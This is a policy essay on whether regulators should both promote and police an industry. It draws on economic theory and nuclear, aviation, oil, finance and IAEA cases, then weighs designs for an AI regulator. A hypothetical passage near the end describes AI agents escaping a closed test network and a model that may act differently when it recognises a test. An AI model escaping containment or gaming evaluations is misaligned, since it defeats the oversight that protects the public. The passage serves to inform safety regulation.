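In their model, an employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each result it can measure. Suppose two tasks are equally tiring, and the worker earns a bonus of α₁ for each unit of work on the first and α₂ for each unit on the second. The worker will divide time between the tasks only if α₁ and α₂ are equal. If nobody can measure the second task, α₂ is zero, and any bonus for the first leads the worker to put all their effort into it. An employer who needs both tasks done may do better to pay no bonus and rely on the work people will do for a fixed wage.

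Suppose an agency has 100 staff, each of whom works either on approving new products or on preventing a disaster. Each person on approvals approves two products a month, which adds £500,000 a year in public benefit. A disaster would cost £800 million, and its yearly probability is one divided by the number of people working on prevention, so with 40 people it is 2.5%. All these numbers are invented.

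| Staff on approvals / prevention | Approvals a month | Yearly benefit of approvals | Expected yearly loss from disaster | Net benefit | Chance of five years without a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 80 | 40 | £10m | £10m | £0 | 94% |
| 60 / 40 | 120 | £30m | £20m | £10m | 88% |
| 80 / 20 | 160 | £40m | £40m | £0 | 77% |
| 90 / 10 | 180 | £45m | £80m | −£35m | 59% |

The public does best with 60 people on approvals and 40 on prevention. But the minister sees a count of approvals every month and may never see a disaster. Moving 20 people from prevention to approvals raises the monthly count by a third, and a director who does this and leaves after five years has a 77% chance of seeing no disaster in that time. The minister would probably call that a success, although the move costs the public £10 million a year on average.

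Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The employer can then reward results in the first job without drawing effort away from the second. An employer can also restrict how people spend their time. In this example, that might mean a rule that the director can't move the 40 prevention staff.

Government officials seldom earn bonuses, but they care about their reputations. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1998) finds that giving an agency several missions weakens its officials' incentives, especially when outsiders can't tell which mission the agency is pursuing. After a poor year for approvals, for example, the director could claim to have been concentrating on safety. *Socially Responsible Agencies* (Tirole, 2022) sums up the result as "grasp all, lose all", meaning that adding tasks usually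 reduces an agency's total effort. Tirole also warns that an agency with a fixed budget may neglect its original mission if politicians care more about a new one.

In *Too Many Things to Do*, Biber (2009) predicts that a US government agency will neglect a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easier to measure, even if its staff want what Congress wants and the industry has no influence over it. His main example is the US Forest Service, which had to both produce timber and protect forests. As timber became more valuable, the service increasingly opened protected areas to logging, and in 1964 Congress took away its power to decide which areas to keep as wilderness.

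### Four agencies

In 1954, Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to continue its weapons programme, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, an official history, Walker and Wellock (2010) describe the pressure to build quickly. American leaders feared falling behind the Soviet Union and Britain, and one AEC commissioner, Willard Libby, worried that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The AEC therefore let companies start building reactors before every safety question had been resolved. In 1956, it gave a group of electricity companies a permit to build an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, despite reservations from its panel of outside safety experts. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without serious harm to the public.

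A loss of credibility, rather than a great accident, ended the AEC. Some of that loss came at public hearings on reactor safety that began in 1972. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019) quotes testimony by Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, that he was astonished by how many experts in the government's own laboratories disagreed with the AEC's official position. Walker and Wellock conclude that the agency's functions "proved to be incompatible" and that it put its military and promotional work first.

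The AEC had tried a milder remedy, separating its regulators from its promoters in 1961 and moving them to different premises in 1963, but both still answered to the same commissioners. In 1973 the commission itself asked for a legal separation. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), President Ford signed the separation into law on 11 October 1974, and two new agencies opened on 19 January 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and the other agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and development.

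The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. On 11 May 1996, a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Oxygen generators in the hold had fed the fire. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, blamed the airline, its maintenance contractor, and the FAA, which had not required smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of hold. The board had recommended such equipment after an earlier fire, but the FAA had judged the cost too high for the benefit.

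In October 1996, ten months before the board reported on its inquiry, Congress amended the FAA's mandate to make safety the highest priority and dropped the word "promoting". Part of the duty to promote aviation remained. Biber notes that the law still required the FAA's head to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics", and in 2009 Biber was still using the agency as an example of conflicting goals.

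From 1982, the Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased seabed for oil drilling, collected the revenue and enforced the safety rules. On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died and about 4.9 million barrels of oil leaked into the sea. The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) found that the MMS had accepted a spill plan from BP that listed walruses among the Gulf's animals and didn't explain how to stop a deep-water blowout. Six years earlier, a consultant had warned the MMS that the device meant to stop blowouts might not work in deep water, but the agency had required no changes.

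President Obama's commission of inquiry concluded in January 2011 that, from the start, the MMS had an incentive to encourage drilling because it brought in revenue. The commission also found that the agency lacked money and engineering expertise. A month after the explosion, the Interior Department had already announced that it would break up the agency. *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) quotes the department's secretary, Ken Salazar, as saying that the agency's "three distinct and conflicting missions" had to be divided. By October 2011, separate offices handled leasing, revenue and safety.

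**Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA)** regulated reactors from inside the industry ministry, which promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami cut off electricity at the Fukushima Daiichi power station, and three reactors melted down. In July 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident "manmade". It found that NISA and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cause a total loss of power, and it blamed collusion between government, regulators and the company. In September 2012, Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. Its staff are generally barred from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power.

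### Does removing the second goal work?

These cases all involve agencies that got into trouble, so they can't show how often a dual mandate causes it. They seem to suggest that one agency shouldn't both promote and regulate an industry, but a fair test would also include agencies that managed two goals well and agencies that failed with only one.

In *Structured to Fail?*, the political scientist Christopher Carrigan disputes the usual account of the MMS, challenging the claim that competing missions explain the Gulf oil spill, the financial crisis and Fukushima. He points out that the MMS's revenue and safety staff worked in largely separate parts of the agency. He thinks its enthusiasm for drilling came mainly from elected politicians and a public that wanted more oil. *Why Agencies Fail*, a blog post about an interview with the former head of the agency's Gulf office, similarly argues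 that the MMS sped up permits because members of Congress from the region expected it to.

If Carrigan's argument is right, a separate safety agency would have faced the same politicians. The shortage of inspectors would also have remained. An Interior Department review in 2010 found that the Gulf region had about 55 inspectors for roughly 3,000 offshore facilities. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2016 that the new safety bureau still hadn't fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. Carrigan's argument doesn't rule out the dual mandate as part of the cause, since one director was responsible for all three missions and could decide which staff and warnings got attention. But it suggests that the break-up dealt with only part of the problem.

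Splitting an organisation by law does not immediately change the habits of its staff. The NRC had been separate from the nuclear promoters for four years when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. President Carter's commission of inquiry found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived in the new agency.

The Boeing 737 MAX is probably the most serious counterexample. The FAA certified it in 2017, two decades after Congress had made safety the agency's highest priority. The plane's software could push the nose down if one sensor gave a faulty reading. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

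Investigators for a House of Representatives committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who were supposed to act for the FAA but were paid by Boeing. The investigators also found cases where FAA managers, at Boeing's urging, had overruled the agency's own experts. In December 2020, Congress responded by tightening control of employees doing such delegated work and requiring companies to disclose more about safety-critical software.

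The delegation of certification work is a more direct explanation than the FAA's remaining duty to encourage aviation. Supporters of a strict split could point to that duty, and it may have contributed. But delegation saves public money, and Boeing's engineers knew the plane better than any official could, so an agency whose only goal was safety would also have been tempted to delegate.

Splitting is one of several remedies that Biber compares:

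| Remedy | American example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators make the decision themselves | Only Congress can create or abolish wilderness areas | It takes up legislators' time |
| Give each goal to a different agency | The break-up of the AEC | Connected goals still need coordination |
| Make the agency study the neglected goal | Environmental impact statements, about 500 a year in 2002 | Staff may resist |
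| Let another agency comment | Agencies responding to each other's plans | The first agency can ignore the advice |
| Let another agency block a decision | The wildlife service protecting endangered species | More lawsuits and delay |

He thinks a split has limited use because many goals can't be separated. It would be absurd, for example, to have different agencies in charge of logging, mining and grazing on the same piece of land. They would need another body to settle their disputes, and that body would then have several conflicting goals. Tirole accepts that someone has to settle the disputes. In an earlier paper, he and Dewatripont argued that it can be better to have separate agencies advocate for each goal and a prime minister decide between them. The public can then at least see who made the trade-off.

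Requiring an agency to study the neglected goal can also change the agency from within. American agencies hired biologists and other specialists to write environmental impact statements, and in time these specialists influenced decisions that engineers and foresters used to make alone.

### When safety is the only goal

A regulator with no duty to promote an industry can be too cautious, because the public blames it for an accident but hardly notices the benefits it delays. In the example of the 100 staff, a director who fears only a disaster might put 80 people on prevention and 20 on approvals. That costs the public £10 million a year compared with the best division, the same as putting 20 on prevention and 80 on approvals.

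Critics say this has happened at the NRC. The commission authorised no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, said it spent over $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its application for design approval. Applicants also pay the NRC about $300 for each hour its staff spend on a review, so the applicant, not the regulator, pays for a slow review.

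The NRC isn't the only reason for the lack of new reactors. Building costs were high, electricity demand grew slowly and gas became cheap. The NRC approved two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia in 2012. They came into service about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, largely because of construction problems. The criticism of the NRC is more convincing for new designs, because the cost of review alone can deter a small company.

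Congress accepted part of the criticism. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 required the NRC to change its mission statement so that licensing wouldn't unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. Since January 2025, the NRC's stated mission has been to protect the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. President Trump went further in May 2025, ordering the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, consider the economic benefits of nuclear power and finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. The next month, he dismissed one of its commissioners.

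Fifty years after the AEC was broken up, the American government has moved part of the way back toward having one agency both promote and regulate nuclear power. The NRC still doesn't fund or build reactors, and safety remains central to its mission. But the deadline for its decisions matters more than the wording of its mission, because late decisions are easier to count than safety checks that inspectors skip to finish on time.

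Japan shows that excessive caution can also cause deaths. After the Fukushima accident, all its nuclear power stations stopped, and electricity prices rose as the country burned more imported fuel. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that higher prices led people to heat their homes less, and that the extra deaths in cold weather outnumbered those from the accident. The new regulator was only partly responsible, since local governments and courts also kept reactors closed. The economists' estimate also depends on how well they separated the effect of prices from other changes after the disaster.

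### Ranking the goals in British finance

Parliament has tried to stop financial regulators from neglecting either supervision or competitiveness by giving them two goals of unequal rank. Before the 2008 crisis, the Financial Services Authority had to consider Britain's competitive position, and critics later blamed its light supervision for bank failures. Parliament dropped that duty when it replaced the authority in 2013. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 brought competitiveness back as a secondary goal.

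The Act gives a secondary objective to the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how firms treat customers and markets, and to the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of banks and insurers. A secondary objective is a goal that a regulator must pursue only so far as its main goal allows. Here the goal is to help the British economy grow and compete internationally. If two rules protect depositors equally well, the regulator should choose the one that is better for growth, but it can't choose a rule that fails to protect depositors in order to attract more banks.

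In January 2025, the Prudential Regulation Authority delayed Britain's adoption of new international bank capital rules by a year, to January 2027. It cited the effect on competitiveness and uncertainty about when the United States would adopt the rules. If the rules make banks safer, the delay gave up some safety for growth. The regulator could argue that a year's delay hardly affects the risk, but nobody could check that unless a crisis happened during the year.

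The main criticism in reviews has been that the secondary objective has had too little effect. In *Growing pains* (June 2025), the House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee criticised slow approvals, high compliance costs and a risk-averse culture. It also wanted better ways to measure what the regulators were doing for growth. The next month, the government said it would cut the legal deadline for deciding new firms' complete applications from six months to four.

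More measurement may well improve the service, but it could also weaken the ranking of the two goals. On Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, staff will put more effort into the goal that is measured, even if the law puts it second. Ministers can add to the pressure. In January 2025, they replaced the chair of the competition authority while urging regulators to do more for growth. The secondary objective is a sensible compromise on paper, but it hasn't yet been tested in a banking crisis, and it is too early to say whether the main goal would take priority in practice.

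### The International Atomic Energy Agency

Since 1957, the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has required it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure as far as it can that its help serves no military purpose. One department helps countries with projects such as cancer treatment and crop research, while another sends inspectors to check that governments aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons.

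The IAEA's two functions support each other more than the AEC's did. Many poorer countries joined for the technical help. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspection as part of a bargain that includes access to peaceful technology. Inspection is also easier to measure than most kinds of safety work. Inspectors can compare a country's records with what they find, using as a benchmark the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

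The IAEA's worst failure was missing the full extent of Iraq's secret programme to enrich uranium in the 1980s, which had little to do with the agency's role in promoting nuclear energy. Inspectors visited the sites Iraq had declared but lacked the access and information to search effectively for undeclared ones. The world learned the programme's full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997, the IAEA responded with a stronger type of agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but only in countries that accept it.

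Combining technical help with inspections does have a drawback. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the IAEA had given more than $55 million of technical help over eleven years to Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, all of which the United States then listed as sponsors of terrorism. It also found that the agency didn't systematically screen projects for their potential to spread weapons technology. The IAEA could refuse more projects, but the governments it turned down would have less reason to let inspectors in.

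## Deciding whether one AI regulator should hold both goals

The history of nuclear and oil regulators suggests that an agency with two goals tends to neglect the one that is harder to measure. Before applying this lesson to AI, a government has to work out what kind of "single AI regulator" is being proposed. The term can mean one body that covers all AI, from tools that read medical scans to frontier models, or one body that both promotes AI and guards against catastrophe. A government can accept either idea and reject the other.

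### Coverage and purpose

Two British parliamentary committees have recently proposed regulators with different coverage. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by MPs and peers, calls for one body to oversee AI across the whole economy. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a regulator for high-risk systems, mainly frontier models. Neither proposal lists promoting the industry among the regulator's functions.

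| | Promotes AI and controls its dangers | Only controls its dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Covers all AI | South Korea's science ministry | The Joint Committee's proposed body |
| Mainly covers the most capable models | The EU AI Office, in its enforcement work | The Business Committee's proposed regulator |

Whether one regulator should cover both specialised and frontier AI depends mostly on skills. Few people could inspect both, because checking an AI that reads mammograms requires an understanding of radiology and clinical trials, while checking whether AI agents can escape from a data centre requires an understanding of computer security. But a single regulator gives the public one place to complain and leaves fewer gaps between regulators' responsibilities.

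Combining the two goals in one regulator is much less dangerous for specialised AI than for frontier AI, because outsiders can more easily see when the regulator fails. Hospitals can count the cancers that a scan reader misses, so a medical regulator that approved tools too eagerly would soon have to explain the results. A frontier regulator is harder to check because nobody can count the catastrophes it has prevented.

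A regulator with a wide remit could neglect catastrophic risks even if it had no duty to promote AI. Suppose it has 200 staff and receives 10,000 complaints a year about ordinary harms, such as unfair rejections by hiring software. At two working days each, the complaints would occupy about 90 people. If complaints doubled, they would occupy about 180 and leave about 20 for everything else, including frontier models. The complaints would often be justified and newspapers would report the backlog, so the regulator would be under pressure to assign staff to them. A law that creates such a regulator should reserve money and staff for frontier work.

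### Five designs

Four of the five designs are public bodies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the other, which is the least familiar, in an essay in summer 2026. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private American body that makes and enforces rules for broker-dealers, the firms that trade shares and bonds. FINRA's members fund it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

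| Design | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Conflict of interest | Gaps in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator with equal goals | Weak if ministers judge it by growth | Pooled | Fast | High | Few |
| One regulator with safety first, growth second | Better, if somebody enforces the ranking | Pooled | Fast | Moderate | Few |
| Separate promoter, tester and regulator | Strong, if each has its own legal powers and budget | Split, unless they share a tester | Slower, except in emergencies | Low | Disputes over who handles what |
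| Existing sector regulators with a coordinator | Varies | Good on uses, poor on models | Slow when several are involved | Varies | Training and internal use |
| Industry-funded body under state supervision | Depends on the supervisor | Good, because it can match industry pay | Fast on routine checks, slow on disputes | High | Developers that don't join |

Ranking the goals, as Parliament did for financial regulators, helps only if the law specifies when a regulator may consider growth. A frontier AI regulator might be allowed to consider it only when choosing between safeguards that contain a model equally well.

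Separating the bodies costs more and may spread scarce experts too thinly. A shared tester reduces this problem because the regulator can use its results without hiring a second team. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends that AISI become an independent technical body and stay out of regulation. Companies may reveal their weaknesses more readily to a tester that can't fine them. But the regulator needs findings it can act on, so the law could let AISI keep its research with companies confidential while requiring it to pass on the results of compulsory tests.

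Sector regulators have more mixed goals than they appear to. Since 2024, Ofcom, the communications regulator, has had a legal duty to consider economic growth. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added innovation and competition to the matters that the data protection regulator must consider. These duties are weaker than a full dual mandate, but a coordinator would inherit them.

Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk praised Hassabis's proposal. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. An industry body could pay enough to hire engineers from the laboratories, which government agencies struggle to do, and could update its technical rules without waiting for Congress.

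However, FINRA works because it enforces statutes that Congress passed, and because a public agency, the SEC, approves its rules and reviews its decisions. No such statute or agency exists for frontier AI. Ramzanali and Lenhart quote Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, who says self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework". Better Markets, a campaign group, finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers well even with the SEC's supervision.

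A regulator that depends on its members' fees is also easier to pressure if it has few members. FINRA collects fees from more than 3,000 firms, so it can afford to lose one. A frontier AI body might have five large members. If they split a $200 million budget equally, any one of them could threaten to leave and withdraw $40 million. Britain's financial regulators are also funded by the firms they supervise, but those firms can't stop paying and don't run the regulators. Hassabis's design would need similar terms, which would make it close to an ordinary public regulator funded by fees.

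### The British disagreement

The Joint Committee on Human Rights begins its case for a single body with gaps in British law. It complains in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that the law mostly applies when somebody uses an AI system, so responsibility falls on the user and not the designer. A company that buys biased hiring software may be held responsible for it, although only the developer could have found the fault during training. Developers can also use contracts to pass liability on to their customers.

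The committee thinks people don't know which of the existing regulators to complain to. These regulators may also miss a fault in a widely used model if each receives only a few of the complaints about it. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, the new body would keep a public record of incidents. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* adds that the body would approve high-risk uses in advance, could withdraw products from the market, and could order remedies for individuals without an expensive court case.

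The Business Committee is more worried about what happens inside AI companies, which judge the safety of their own models, so it wants a regulator that can intervene during training. SCL reports that this regulator would deal with "designated" high-risk systems. Ministers could presumably designate a dangerous biological design tool as well as a frontier model, whereas a threshold based only on compute could miss the biological tool.

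The two committees disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both want a statutory regulator independent of the companies, and both would keep AISI as a separate source of technical evidence. The Joint Committee would also put AISI on a statutory footing and require developers of powerful models to submit new ones to it. The committees differ mainly on whether the body that oversees frontier models should also handle complaints about hiring software.

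Existing regulators prefer coordination. Witnesses from Ofcom, the data protection regulator and the Equality and Human Rights Commission gave evidence to the Joint Committee in February 2026. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that they argued AI has so many uses that regulators who know each field should handle it. They want to work more closely together, building on a forum that four regulators set up in 2020. They also said that a lack of money was a bigger problem than a lack of legal powers. The equality commission's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair described as equivalent to a 35% cut.

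Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, replied that medicines also do great good and great damage, and no developed country would go without a medicines regulator. The comparison suits frontier models better than AI in general, because a medicines regulator judges one kind of product with one kind of evidence, the clinical trial, while no single test would suit a drone, a scan reader and a chatbot.

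The regulators have a good case on discrimination and privacy, where they already have laws and experience to draw on, but a weak one on frontier models. They told the committee that they can't approve or refuse new AI products, and none of them supervises training. They also have a stake in the decision, since a new body could take some of their work and money.

Some proposals fall between these positions. Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* would give a central body legal authority to lead the sector regulators and fill the gaps between them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development alongside existing regulators for particular uses. The second proposal seems to fit the distinction between specialised and frontier AI best. Sector regulators could keep overseeing scan-reading AI and self-driving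 taxis, where holding both goals does less harm, and the new regulator could concentrate on dangers that none of them covers.

Opinion polls don't help much with this choice, because both committees could claim the public support they show. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* reported in 2025 that nearly four in five people in a YouGov poll supported a UK AI regulator, and about three-quarters supported legal powers for AISI.

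### What the government has said

In January 2025, the previous prime minister's government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, but it enacted neither measure (Society for Computers & Law, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025). Burnham's AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the Business Committee's chair in a letter of 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

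Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reported that ministers had two months to answer the Joint Committee, which took them to mid-November. The usual two-month deadline for answering the Business Committee's report falls in mid-January 2027. The government's latest public policy statement, on 30 November, announced international standards and an AI Cabinet Committee but no regulator. According to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*, the government has also resisted a single regulator for cyber security, which Lord Birt proposed in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

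The AI Cabinet Committee has both goals. That is reasonable for a group of ministers, because somebody has to weigh the two goals and voters can remove ministers. The weakness is that governments normally keep cabinet papers private for about 20 years, so the public won't see how the committee weighed a particular risk unless the prime minister decides to explain it.

A new regulator would take time to build. Meakin-Durrant (2026), in *Westminster ‘must get better at governing for a world with AI’*, quotes a minister in the previous government as saying that the Online Safety Act took eight years. A quicker first step would be to give AISI a legal right to test frontier models. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is already before Parliament, and Lord Tarassenko has proposed amendments to it on AISI's powers.

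### AISI's remit and independence

AISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The press release, headed "Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth", also announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore how the company's models could improve public services.

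The evidence suggests that this has not displaced AISI's work on catastrophic risk. AISI has kept studying loss of control, and its directors' letter to Burnham in November 2026 was blunter than most government documents. Critics could still argue that growth has displaced safety, and the Joint Committee noted an apparent shift to narrower security concerns to encourage innovation. The clearest loss was AISI's interest in bias, which explains part of the gap the Joint Committee wants a new body to fill.

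AISI's independence is less secure than its technical reputation. No statute protects its budget, its access to models or its right to publish. Burnham asked it to publish the November letter, but a prime minister who disliked the letter could have kept it private. Ministers can also easily rearrange the institutions around AISI, as they did with the science department, which used to house it and no longer exists.

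Its access to frontier models is just as fragile, because it depends on companies' goodwill and is likely to fail when a company has something to hide. In August, Narayan said that Britain saw almost every frontier model from the major Western companies before release, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. In September, reports emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic would withhold new models.

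Funding also creates a potential conflict of interest. Nation.Cymru's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* reports that the October 2026 Budget gave AISI an extra £120 million to develop standards. The same Budget announced a biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic and £100 million from the government. The laboratory may be worth having, but if AISI found a serious fault in either company's model, ministers would have to act against a firm that was helping to pay for one of their own projects.

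### Bodies that already combine the roles

**The EU AI Office** is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency. The Commission created it in January 2024 to develop European expertise in AI, encourage the technology's use and apply the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It originally had one unit for regulation and compliance, one for safety, and three for research, innovation and uses that benefit society. The Commission planned for about 140 staff and started the office with roughly €46.5 million from existing digital funds.

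The evidence on whether promoting AI has displaced controlling it is mixed. In July 2025, the Commission refused requests from large companies to pause the AI Act, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect the next month. That November, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, citing simpler regulation and competitiveness. The same proposal would have given the AI Office more power over products built on general-purpose models. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, whose president threatened tariffs in August 2025 against countries with digital rules he disliked. A fine on an American developer would therefore involve trade as well as safety. The AI Office gained the power to enforce its rules with fines only in August 2026, so its record is too short to judge.

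South Korea's science ministry combines the roles most openly. The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires it to write a national AI plan every three years and to support data centres, training data and AI companies. It also enforces the rules on high-impact uses and on models trained with very large amounts of computing. In August 2025, the ministry chose five teams to build national foundation models with public support. If one of those models became dangerous, the ministry would have to restrict a product it had sponsored.

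South Korea's penalties are tiny compared with its support for AI. It budgeted about 10 trillion won (roughly $7 billion) for AI across all ministries in 2026, while the largest fine under the Act is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The developer in the earlier example, with $50 billion in annual revenue, would earn that in 13 seconds. The ministry said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines. The delay alone doesn't prove neglect, because companies need time to learn new rules, but together with the low fines it suggests that growth comes first. The country's AI safety institute, which started with plans for about 30 staff, is part of a research institute that the same ministry oversees.

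CAISI tests models but doesn't regulate them. No act of Congress created it. In June 2025, the US commerce secretary removed "Safety" from its name and told it to test models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, serve as the industry's main contact in government, and guard against what the administration considers burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Its $10 million budget would pay for about 40 people at $250,000 each a year.

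In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek behind American ones in performance and security. The findings may well be right, but foreign officials have reason to check them because CAISI's job includes supporting American companies. CAISI has since stopped publishing its research, which makes checking harder. The signs of displacement are strongest in this case, although politics and a small budget may explain more of them than the mixture of goals does.

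The leading frontier AI bills in Congress would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI and also promotes American AI exports. Under Anthropic's draft, no other federal agency could suspend a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If Commerce were reluctant to harm a successful exporter, nobody else in the executive branch could act. Ramzanali and Lenhart prefer a new expert agency, but it would also handle competition and data protection, so Congress would still have to rank its duties.

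### A drug-discovery model that fails a containment test

Suppose a developer in London has a general-purpose model that can plan experiments and run specialised chemistry tools. Having it three months earlier is worth £100 million to drug companies. Before release, evaluators run its agents 1,000 times in a closed network, and in four runs an agent gets onto the internet. The developer fixes the fault, and no agent gets out in another 1,000 runs.

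That second result is weaker than it sounds. By a standard statistical rule, no failures in *n* runs gives 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. Here that limit is 0.3%, so 100,000 runs could still produce up to 300 escapes. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, evaluators would need about 300,000 clean runs, and even those would be weak evidence if the model behaved differently when it recognised a test.

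As a middle course, drug companies could use the model on computers with no internet connection, which might preserve £70 million of the benefit.

| | One regulator with equal goals | Separate promoter, tester and regulator | Industry-funded body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The director | The regulator, under a limit set by ministers | A panel of the body, under a state supervisor |
| Main evidence | Its own staff's test results and estimate of benefits | AISI's tests and the promoter's published estimate | The developer's tests, checked by the body's examiners |
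| Likely decision | Release with monitoring | Offline use only, until the model meets the limit | Release if the repair satisfies the industry code |
| Who can appeal | The developer, to a tribunal | The developer, to a tribunal, and outsiders with evidence of danger | The developer, to the supervisor and then the courts |

If the two goals have equal weight, the director must compare a definite £100 million with a danger that nobody can price. The second test gives the director a respectable reason to approve. A developer would appeal against a refusal it disliked, but nobody is likely to appeal against an approval, because outsiders may never see the test results. A campaign group could ask a court to review an approval, but British judges mainly consider whether a decision was lawful and would seldom reconsider the science.

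Suppose the bodies are separate and ministers have already set a limit of one escape in 100,000 runs. AISI reports that the model hasn't met it, and the promoter explains what patients would lose from a delay. The regulator can't relax the limit to avoid that loss, but it can allow offline use because that removes the route the agents used to escape. If ministers think the limit is too strict, they can't waive it for one company, but they can change it for every developer through a public order that Parliament can debate. The process might take a month, so the regulator would need power to stop the release in the meantime.

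The industry body's decision would depend largely on who wrote its rules. If members agreed to require "reasonable steps" against escape, the repair and the second test would probably be enough. The examiners may be the best engineers of the three groups, but they are judging one of the few companies that pay them. Disputes could also be slow to resolve. In 2024, an American appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI body might likewise have to wait for its supervisor's review before enforcing its strongest penalty, and the supervisor would need its own testers to judge whether the body was right.

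A regulator that put safety first and growth second could reach the same result as the separate bodies if the limit was set in law. Without a published limit, its director could decide that 0.3% was safe enough and then base the decision on the £100 million.

### A checklist for judging a proposed regulator

1. **Which harms must it prevent?** The law should name them. A duty to make AI "safe and beneficial" leaves the director to choose.
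2. **Does it have a growth duty, and when does that duty apply?** Growth should affect only the choice between options that meet the same safety limit.
3. **Who sets the acceptable risk?** Look for a published limit that elected ministers must defend, and check that they can't waive it for one company.
4. **Does its power start early enough?** It should cover training and internal use, as well as products on sale. The law should also say who inspects military models.
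5. **Can it test a model without the developer's consent?** If access is voluntary, ask what happened the last time a company refused.
6. **Can the tester publish bad news?** A tester that needs a minister's permission is not independent of the minister.
7. **Who pays for it?** Fees from industry are acceptable if the law makes them compulsory and no payer helps to choose the staff.
8. **Who can dismiss its head?** The law should list the grounds, and a disappointing number of approvals shouldn't be one of them.
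9. **How quickly can it stop a model?** Run a drill on a weekend and time it, from the first evidence to an order that the developer must obey.
10. **Who can appeal?** Both a developer facing a refusal and outsiders who fear an approval need a route, and a safety order should normally stay in force during the appeal.
11. **What does it count each month?** If the figures cover approvals but not containment drills or missed warnings, staff will learn which work matters to their careers.
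12. **Is money for frontier work protected?** In a body that covers all AI, check whether the director could move those staff to clear a backlog of complaints.
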